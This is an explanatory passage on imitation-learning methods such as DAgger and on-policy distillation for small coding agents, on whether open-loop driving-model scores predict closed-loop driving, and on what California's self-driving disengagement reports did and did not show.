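- The researchers normally discarded runs in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. Leaving them in cut the 32B student's result to 36.4%, though they made up less than 4% of the data.
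- Handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave 31%, 32.4% and 32.6%. Later handovers look slightly better, but the whole range amounts to 8 tasks out of 500, which could be chance.

The repetitive runs had all passed their tests, so a successful run can contain many bad actions. A student that copies the whole run learns those too.

### Mixing the expert and the student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the expert or the student is picked at random to act. The expert labels every turn, including those where the student acts, and the student trains on all the labels. The expert was a 30B coding model, the students had 4B and 8B parameters, and training took five rounds of 512 tasks each.

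They compared this with three other training methods. The first was cloning the expert's successful runs. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the student for runs that pass the tests. The third was *on-policy distillation*, in which the student completes whole runs and trains to bring its probabilities for each word closer to the expert's. It is closely related to DAgger with β at 0, and *UOPD* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to distill a large model into a small one. The comparison also included a variant in which the student starts a run and the expert finishes it. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, excluding 34 that would not run on their system.

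| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger solved 17 or 18 more of the 466 tasks than on-policy distillation, a modest lead that appears for both students. This comparison is the fairest in the table because both methods used the same training settings and number of rounds. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, against 2,338 for the others, so its low score is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Cloning had only 684 successful runs to learn from. But in a separate comparison with equal numbers of training examples, the cloned 4B student peaked at 20% on a 100-task subset and then fell to 19%, while DAgger's reached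 26%.

The expert stayed involved throughout this experiment. The mixing parameter β fell from 1 to 0.6 and stayed there, so the student had only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The training runs therefore cannot have strayed far into the kind of trouble a student working alone would get into, and the experiment does not meet the requirement that β average out to 0.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tested what happens when the expert keeps helping throughout training. They trained a 1.7B student on text simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. With β fixed at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the student finished 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, while its score for partial progress rose from 34.4 to 35.9. When β instead declined smoothly to 0, both measures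 were higher, at 19.9% and 37.9. They conclude that a student with constant help learns to copy intermediate steps but not to recover by itself. The two measures may have moved in opposite directions at fixed β partly because the household tasks give no partial credit and count only toward the share of tasks finished.

Letting the student act alone from the start also has a drawback. In plain on-policy distillation, the researchers found that the expert model assigned lower and lower probability to the student's words as a run went on. They take this to mean that the expert's guidance becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The measurement alone can't establish that, because a reliable expert would also assign low probability to a student's bad moves. But if they are right, the expert's labels are least reliable in the states where the student most needs them.

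Newer methods adjust how often the expert intervenes to suit the situation. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the student proposes an action, and a score s measures how far its word probabilities are from the expert's. The probability that the expert replaces the proposal is s/(1 + s), which is 9% for s = 0.1 and 50% for s = 1, so the expert intervenes less often as the student comes to resemble it. On simulated science tasks, a 1.7B-parameter student trained this way succeeded 27.5% of the time, compared with 17.1% after plain on-policy distillation.

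### What the expert has to provide

All these methods need an expert who can say what to do in the states the learner reaches. A small model can learn from a larger one, but a developer whose model is already the strongest has no better model to ask. People are slow and find the job awkward. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that the expert has to give quick control signals without feeling their effect. Someone who turns a steering wheel while the car obeys a different driver soon loses the sense of how much to turn. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, warn that this lowers the quality of the labels and can be unsafe.

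The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss, or DAgger's guarantee may be no better than the quadratic one for cloning. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that such recovery is often impossible where risks are high. In their alternative, the expert takes control when the learner's proposed action looks much worse than the expert's own. This keeps the run out of the most damaging states, but someone has to estimate how bad each action would be before the learner takes it.

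Whether the expert's labels are worth the effort depends on how that effort is measured. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, count whole labeled runs. They show that no interactive method can in general do better than cloning with the logarithmic loss if the learner uses the same rule at every step and can represent the expert exactly. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labeled states instead. Their version of DAgger runs the policy, picks one state at random, asks the expert to label only that state and immediately updates the policy.

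Their guarantees imply that this beats cloning if an interactive label costs much less than R/u times as much as one step of an ordinary recording, where R is the largest possible total loss over a run. For a 100-step run with R = 100 and u = 3, R/u is about 33. They also tested the method on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labeled states, though the gain was smaller on the easier robots.

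The learner does not always need new labels from the expert. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on the usual imitation benchmarks, because the learner could represent the expert and had enough data. They expect many practical problems to be harder but still manageable without new labels, provided the expert's recordings include every kind of state the learner will reach and a simulator can be used to measure how often it reaches them. The learner does need new labels when it cannot match the expert exactly and also reaches states the expert never visits.

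Finally, an agent can learn from its own mistakes only by making them. Mistakes did no lasting harm in Super Tux Kart, where the game put the fallen kart back on the track, or for the software agents, which worked on isolated copies of the code. An agent connected to a real mailbox, however, would send real emails. The expert could review each action before it was carried out and stop the harmful ones, but then the data would contain no examples of what to do after a harmful action.

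### Testing on the policy's own states

DAgger's reasoning applies to tests as well as training. To measure the error rate ε in the bound uTε, a tester has to let the policy run, save the states it reaches and have the expert label them, without adding those labels to the training data. The result is still a per-step score, but it covers the situations the policy gets itself into.

Li, Qiang and colleagues let each student work alone on 100 software tasks and measured how far its word probabilities were from the expert's in the states it reached. For the cloned 4B student, this gap first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training on the expert's runs raised it to 0.126. For the DAgger student, it stayed near 0.10.

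A test set built this way goes out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the firm saves 1,000 labeled states from its expense-report agent and then retrains the agent. The new version may stop confusing decimal points but start filing receipts under the wrong year. Because the saved states include many examples of the old mistake but none of the new one, the test is open-loop again for the new agent. DAgger collects new runs in every round for the same reason. States from runs where the expert helped are also a poor substitute for states from the agent's unassisted runs, since they show how it behaves under supervision.

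Even a fresh score doesn't measure how much the errors matter. In the household tasks, Liu, Luo and colleagues found that their method and plain on-policy distillation had similar losses late in training, but students trained with their method kept finishing more tasks. The two losses come from different sets of runs, which may explain part of the gap. They are also averaged over words, so a harmless change of phrasing can count as much as choosing the wrong object to pick up.

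## Driving models: prediction error against actual driving

Researchers can test a driving model both open-loop and closed-loop, using a simulator for the closed-loop test so that crashes are harmless. Testing enough models both ways shows how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results. Several groups have made this comparison since 2018 and found anything from almost no relationship to a close one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which recordings they used and how they scored predictions.

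### Forty-five networks in one simulator

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car through CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. The networks learned from the driving of an expert program that knew the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and returned a steering angle. The networks differed in depth, loss function and training data, which ranged from 12 minutes of driving to 80 hours. Some trained on images from two side cameras as well as the forward one, or on driving in which the researchers deliberately disturbed the expert's steering.

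The offline test measured each network's squared steering error on recorded expert driving. In the online test, each network made 25 trips among other cars and pedestrians, and the researchers counted how many trips reached their destination. The main results come from a town and weather that the networks had not trained on. The researchers tested the networks at several points during training and kept the half of the results with the lowest steering error.

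The correlation between steering error and success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means an exact one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success rate. Steering error was measured on forward-camera images of undisturbed expert driving, the kind of test that most earlier work had used.

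Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One was trained on the forward camera with squared error as its loss, the other on all three cameras with absolute error. On the recording, both often deviated from the expert, and neither looked obviously worse. When they drove, the first network crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the second completed most of its trials. The first network had made one large error in a turn on the recording, but such a short error hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

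In their detailed results, three networks had even closer squared errors in the new town (0.0065, 0.0066 and 0.0066), but they completed 9, 14 and 1 of their 25 trips. The network that completed only one had trained on forward-camera images of undisturbed driving, much like the version of ALVINN that drove off the bicycle path.

Better test data made the offline score more informative. When the recordings included disturbed driving, in which the expert had to correct its course, the correlation rose to 0.54. With images from all three cameras, it reached 0.77, which accounts for 59% of the variation. The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images roughly match the view from a car heading the wrong way. Pomerleau had used similar shifted views to train a network.

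A different error measure also helped, even on the forward camera alone. Absolute error correlated with success at 0.61, while the number of steering angles wrongly classified as left, straight or right correlated at 0.65. Two other measures did no better than absolute error, although the researchers had expected them to. One gave more weight to errors at high speed, and the other added up errors over successive steps to detect a steady drift to one side.

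Developers mostly use an offline score to choose between versions of a model. Codevilla and colleagues simulated 12 of these choices, including which loss function or how much training data to use. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12. Picking at random would have been right between four and five times on average, since several choices had only two options and two of the choices ended in ties. When the score instead counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the expert's steering angle by more than 10%, the version with the best score was the best driver in 10 of the 12.

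The exact correlations may not carry over to other settings. The tests took place in a simulator, and the networks only steered, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. A network that would have failed to brake for a pedestrian was therefore not penalized. Dropping the worse half of the results probably lowered the correlation, because a relationship is harder to see within a narrow range, but developers rarely need a benchmark to tell a half-trained network from a good one. The success rates are also noisy. For a network that succeeds half the time, chance alone moves the result of 25 trips by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

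The online measures did not fully agree with each other either. The distance a car covered toward its goal correlated at only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions, so no single offline score could have predicted both well.

### Raising the score without driving better

The nuPlan benchmark draws on 1,300 hours of real driving to test planners, the parts of self-driving systems that decide where the car should go over the next few seconds. It gives each planner an open-loop and a closed-loop score, both from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how close the planned path comes to the path a human took over the next eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making too little progress. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based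 Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners that did well on one score often did badly on the other. The closed-loop scores below are for traffic that reacts to the car.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (fixed rules) | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and simulation) | 42 | 92 |
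| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned correction) | 84 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula from 2000 that keeps the car in the middle of its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. In one scenario, its plan followed a different lane from the human driver's, so its prediction error was high, even though it stayed on the road throughout. PDM-Open, a small network, predicted the human's lane correctly. When it drove the car, however, it extrapolated from its own small errors and eventually left the road.

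PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly how the open-loop score can mislead. It starts from PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best. A network then adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller uses just the first two seconds of each plan before a new one arrives, so the adjustment never affects the driving, yet it doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When the researchers let the network adjust the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

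Giving a network more information can also raise its open-loop score while lowering its closed-loop score. A version of PDM-Open that received only the car's current motion scored 69 in open loop and 51 in closed loop. With the previous two seconds of motion added, it scored 72 and 38. The closed-loop score probably dropped because the past motion is a human's in a recording but includes the network's own errors when the network drives.

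The closed-loop score has its own weaknesses. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents results from nuPlan's developers, also found that learned planners led in open loop and rule-based ones in closed loop. It warns that the simulated traffic follows rules much like those of the Intelligent Driver Model, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. This can't be the main reason the planner does well, because in Dauner and colleagues' tests it scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. But the human driver's recorded path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, so the closed-loop score is not a pure measure of good driving. The planners also received the exact positions of everything around them, so the tests did not measure perception.

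On another popular dataset, nuScenes, most of the test was easy. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple network that used no cameras or other sensors to perceive its surroundings. Its average distance from the human's path was about 20% lower than that of methods that did use them. However, one of its inputs was the car's past path, which a human had driven.

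Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed that input in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, along with a driving command such as "turn left". Its planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.35 meters from the human's. Two leading camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 meters when they also received the car's own motion. The network did this well because 73.9% of the data shows driving straight ahead, where the current speed and direction nearly determine the next few seconds.

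The camera-based systems seem to have used the same shortcut. When the researchers replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters.

Averaging across scenes also hid the benefit of map information in turns. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained one of their own models to recognize the road map, its predicted collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall result got worse because turns make up only 13% of the test scenes.

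They did not let the camera-free network drive, so their study does not measure how errors build up. It shows that a model that ignores the road can score well on a test, even before its own mistakes affect what it does next. The camera-free network's planned paths crossed the edge of the road 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD.

### Scoring what a plan would lead to

Open-loop tests can still be useful if the scenes are hard enough and the score measures the right thing. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues this explicitly, and the benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) puts it into practice. The planner sees one real moment of driving and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while everyone else moves as recorded. The score is

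collision measure × road measure × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1. The whole score is zero if the car leaves the drivable area or is at fault in hitting another road user. A plan that safely passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the human driver loses no points for that.

The benchmark also drops scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. This cuts that strategy's score from 79% to 22% and raises the human drivers' score from 91% to 95%. On the filtered test set, a network with no cameras scored 65.6%, compared with roughly 84% for systems with cameras. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the test is still open-loop because the planner acts only once.

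In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a score predicts driving in a different simulator. They gathered published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the car. Bench2Drive's driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. They compared the results using rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if two measures rank the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

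For the composite NAVSIM score, ρ was 0.90 across eight planners. For plain distance from the human's path, the researchers report ρ = −0.36 across seven planners, which is not statistically significant, but the seven pairs of numbers they print give about −0.14. A good error measure should have a correlation close to −1, so distance was a weak predictor of driving performance by either figure. The NAVSIM and distance results are not perfectly comparable because they cover different sets of planners and use different rules for slow driving.

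| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision measure | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
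| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

Three of the 28 pairs of planners change order. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap places at the top, and SafeDrive falls behind both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. SafeDrive has the best collision measure of the eight planners but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A slightly slow car loses little over four seconds on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait at the red one and fall far behind.

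That could well happen, but it does not explain these numbers very well. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and still got better driving scores. The Bench2Drive results in the table also come from a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so caution should have lowered SafeDrive's score relatively little. Chance is another possible explanation. The same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and the gaps behind the three reversals are 6 to 9 points.

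Taken alone, the collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which is too narrow a range to conclude that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. With so few planners, removing one can also change the result a lot. Without SafeDrive, the collision measure's correlation rises to 0.67. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision measure's 0.45, and from about 0.5 to 0.98 for the composite score's 0.90. The composite score is almost certainly related to driving in this group, but the data are too limited to show which of its parts matters most.

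### When lower loss goes with better driving

The strongest evidence in favor of plain prediction error comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of the same design to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and were trained on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Prediction loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute increased.

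They then briefly trained the models to plan for a single car on a given route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The system picked one close to the average of the others, with a bonus for progress, and carried out only its first tenth of a second. As computing power increased, the number of failed simulations fell along a curve similar to that of the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

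The researchers say their results conflict with earlier work because those studies compared models with different designs and training objectives, which can have the same average error for very different reasons. Within one family, a larger model trained on more data probably improves in most situations at once, including those its own actions lead to. The researchers also adjusted each model's progress bonus so that all of them drove about equally assertively. This removed differences in driving style, which can distort a comparison between unrelated planners. The training may have helped too, since the models chose from a finite list of movements and trained on the logarithmic loss, as in the theory under which longer runs need not do extra harm.

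A simulation counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure similarity to a human, which the training loss also rewards, and the report gives no separate figures for collisions. Loss and failures both fell as computing power grew, but this does not show that, of two models of equal size, the one with lower loss drives better. The researchers caution that their range of computing power is too small to establish a precise law. Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo report as showing that the link between loss and failures does not hold across different designs, but the report tested only one design.

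*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern with behavioral cloning. As the training data grew, the prediction losses and the closed-loop rates of collisions and reached goals all followed smooth curves.

Codevilla and colleagues report a similar small experiment, with one network design and increasing amounts of data. In the town where the networks had trained, going from 12 minutes of data to 25 hours cut the squared error from 0.0086 to 0.0007 and raised the success rate from 44% to 76%. In the new town, going from 12 minutes to 5 hours cut the error by four fifths, but the number of completed trips only rose from 0 to 2 out of 25. Even among networks of the same design, then, the error can fall a long way while the car still fails to complete most trips.

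### What makes an offline score predictive

Another experiment helps separate two improvements, scoring what a plan leads to and testing away from the expert's path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage to the NAVSIM test. Before any planner takes the test, software generates camera images from positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two meters to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner first plans from the real scene, then from each of these artificial ones. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores, in which the artificial scenes closest to where the first plan ended count the most.

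The researchers compared this score with eight-second closed-loop simulations for 83 planners. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Simulating the consequences of a single plan gave a correlation of 0.83, and adding the second stage raised it to 0.89, so most of the improvement came from scoring consequences. Codevilla and colleagues had kept steering error as the measure and raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77 just by using different camera views. Scoring consequences and using different views can therefore each help a lot without the other.

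Part of the high correlation comes from the scoring formula. NAVSIM's score is a simplified version of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so Cao and colleagues compared two measures with largely the same components. The comparison with Bench2Drive includes fewer planners but avoids most of this problem, because Bench2Drive has its own simulator and scoring rules.

The second stage also shows how much planners depend on being where the expert would be. One camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images of the same views, so using artificial images barely lowered its score. From the shifted positions, it scored 44.2. The drop is partly because the shifted positions are harder for any planner. Even a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene stayed on the road in only 90.6% of them, compared with 98.8% of the original scenes.

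This test takes about 13 plans per scene, while an eight-second closed-loop simulation takes 80. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with only about three artificial views per scene. A small number of off-path states can recover much of what a full simulation would show, provided they are close to where the planner would go.

The length of the run still matters. NAVSIM reports that its four-second score matched the results of closed-loop simulations better when those simulations also lasted four seconds instead of the usual 15. This is consistent with errors building up after the offline test ends.

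Developers therefore have good reason to trust an offline score when they are comparing versions of one model that differ mainly in size or training data, and they have already checked the score against closed-loop results for that family. For comparing unrelated models, the score needs to measure consequences such as collisions and progress, on difficult scenes that include recoveries from mistakes. Distance from a human's path works poorly for both kinds of comparison, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that it gives only limited evidence of safe driving.

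All the driving in these comparisons was simulated. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown a correlation with performance on real roads, where the most widely published measure is how often a car leaves autonomous mode.

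## What disengagement counts from self-driving tests do and do not show

A *disengagement* happens when the system or the safety driver behind the wheel switches a self-driving car out of autonomous mode during a test. For more than a decade, companies testing self-driving cars on California's roads had to report their disengagements to the state every year. Journalists and campaigners used the reports to compare companies, usually by miles driven per disengagement.

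Disengagement reports do not record what share of a car's individual decisions were right, so they do not directly test whether a car can score well on single actions and still drive badly over a whole trip. But they do show that reducing even a closed-loop test to a count of isolated events loses most of what happened during the run.

### What companies had to report

Under the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, companies testing cars with a driver had to report when the technology failed and autonomous mode switched off, or when safety required the driver to "take immediate manual control". For driverless cars, they had to report any deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Companies had to describe in plain language what caused the disengagements and state who initiated them, what type of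 road they happened on, and whether a driver was on board. They also had to report how many miles each car drove autonomously each month. The requirement applied only to testing, so a company with a permit for commercial service did not have to report disengagements from that service.

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that period, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That is about twice the 4.5 million miles of the year before. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from a campaign group, gives figures from the DMV data for Waymo and two other developers, Zoox and Nuro:

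| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

According to the group's headline, Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, but 646 miles is the average distance between disengagements. If disengagements came at a constant rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have none.

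Zoox's lead over Waymo is too large to be luck. With only 20 disengagements, Zoox's true average could plausibly be between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, but even the lower end is twice Waymo's average. The lead does not show that Zoox's software is safer, since the companies may have driven on different roads and given their drivers different instructions. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles the year before, which could mean worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

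### Six seconds for every intervention

Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA turned interventions into a percentage. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network to steer from camera images, using human driving and shifted and rotated views much like Pomerleau's. They first tested it in a simulator that replayed video from human drives and altered each frame to match where the network had steered. Whenever the virtual car was more than a meter from the center of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in the center. They assumed that a real driver would need six seconds to take control, recenter the car and restart the system, which gives

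autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100.

With 10 interventions in 600 seconds, the human drives for 60 seconds and autonomy is 90%, even though the car drifts out of position once a minute on average. If the drifts came at a constant rate, the chance of a ten-minute trip without one would be about 1 in 22,000. By the same autonomy formula, 98% means an intervention every five minutes and 99.9% means one every 100 minutes.

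On real roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles of a divided highway with no interventions.

The six seconds resemble the quantity u in Ross and colleagues' bound, the penalty for one wrong action if the expert takes over right afterwards. The formula sets that penalty at six seconds for every mistake, whether the car is drifting toward an empty shoulder or an oncoming truck. It also assumes that someone is always there to take over. Because the simulator reset the car after every intervention, the test could not show whether the network would have recovered on its own from further off course.

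### What would have happened without the driver

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, the autonomous run ends before anyone knows how it would have turned out. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. A safety filter creates the same gap when it blocks a language model agent's action. Safety drivers take over when they expect trouble, so the runs they leave alone are the easier ones. This distorts the results more than random takeovers would, and a low crash count may reflect the drivers' skill as much as the software's.

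One remedy is to simulate the missing ending. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in and around Phoenix, almost all of them in 2019 with a trained operator on board. After each disengagement, they worked through these steps:

1. They ran the car's own software from the moment of the takeover on the recorded sensor data, to see where it would have steered.
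2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The third step matters because other people would have reacted differently if the car had maneuvered differently. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and its operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. In the recording, the driver behind never brakes. If the simulation kept the Waymo car slowing but had the driver behind drive exactly as recorded, it would show a rear-end crash that the driver would probably have avoided by braking.

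More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact in simulation, but the few that led to contact changed the safety record a good deal. The researchers counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. The simulated count includes two actual collisions that would have been worse without the operator. In 17 of the 47, they put the chance of at least a minor injury at 10% or more. Of those 17, 13 were simulated, so a record of actual crashes alone would have left out three quarters of the more serious events.

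Four simulated collisions followed the same pattern. The Waymo car was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, when another car tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, but in simulation the software went ahead with the turn and the cars collided. The actual record contains no crash of this type, so it would not have revealed the pattern.

The researchers acknowledge that the simulations have limits. Waymo was evaluating its own product, and it used its own model of human reactions, which gives one response to each situation although real drivers vary. The simulations also cover only a few seconds. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains why longer ones are difficult. When a simulation changes one car's action but everyone else repeats their recorded movements, the results are believable for about a second, roughly the time other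 drivers take to react. After that, the results depend increasingly on the model of the other drivers. A mistake whose effects take a minute to appear, such as entering the wrong lane well before a junction, would be much harder to assess this way.

### Cautious drivers and easy roads

Drivers use their own judgment when deciding to take over. Robohub, a robotics news site, notes that safety drivers typically have instructions to disengage if they have any doubt, but that drivers and companies differ in what they count as doubt. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), some Tesla owners who use the company's driver assistance also described taking over before a maneuver because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car, and it was often unclear whether anything would have gone wrong.

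Some takeovers have little to do with the quality of the driving software's decisions. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software using data from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, is designed to filter these out before training. It separates failures of the driving policy from takeovers with no identifiable reason or an outside cause, such as garbage on the road.

Companies then choose which takeovers to report. Each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Waymo's own figures suggest that the definition can change the count a great deal. The 2020 analysis counted every switch out of autonomous mode, a broader definition than California's. If fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to the 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Yet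 Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement for its California tests a year earlier, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The roads and software differed too, so the definition may not explain the whole fiftyfold difference, but it probably explains most of it.

Routes can change the figure almost as much. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in a city and one per 50,000 miles on a freeway. With that same car, a company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways will report about 8,500 miles per disengagement, while one that drives 90% in the city will report about 1,100. California's reports did list the type of road, but the headline figures people compared did not account for it.

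### A near-crash counts as one

A count also gives every event the same weight. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 disengagements in a year, of which 999 are precautionary and one prevents a crash. A software update then removes 500 of the precautionary ones but adds a second that prevents a crash. Over the same mileage, the total falls to 501 and the miles per disengagement roughly double, but the car is twice as likely to crash if nobody takes over.

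A disengagement can itself put the car in danger. In October 2021, a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that a tiny rounding difference had caused the software to register its location as lost. A disengagement count includes that shutdown as one event, the same as a takeover by a driver who is just being careful.

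*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined disengagements in reports of crashes involving autonomous test cars. Typically, another road user had done something reckless beforehand, or the operator seemed uncomfortable with the car's maneuver. Immediately after 51% of the disengagements, another road user hit the test car. After another 17%, the test car hit another vehicle or an object. These cases show that taking over does not always prevent a crash. But the study covers only drives that ended in a crash, so the percentages do not show how often a takeover leads to a crash or whether companies with more disengagements crash more.

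### What replaced the disengagement reports

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that end disengagement reporting. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and commenters had asked the DMV to replace them, partly to spare companies from having to report routine, harmless deactivations. The DMV wants data on failures rather than on operational decisions and cautious habits.

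The statement describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. If even the regulator described the rule more broadly than its text, companies could easily have interpreted it in different ways.

Under the new rules, as the DMV and the State Assembly describe them, companies report several kinds of event along with their total mileage:

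- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone drives it, on site or remotely, or retrieves it. The report must say how long it stood there and whether it blocked emergency vehicles.
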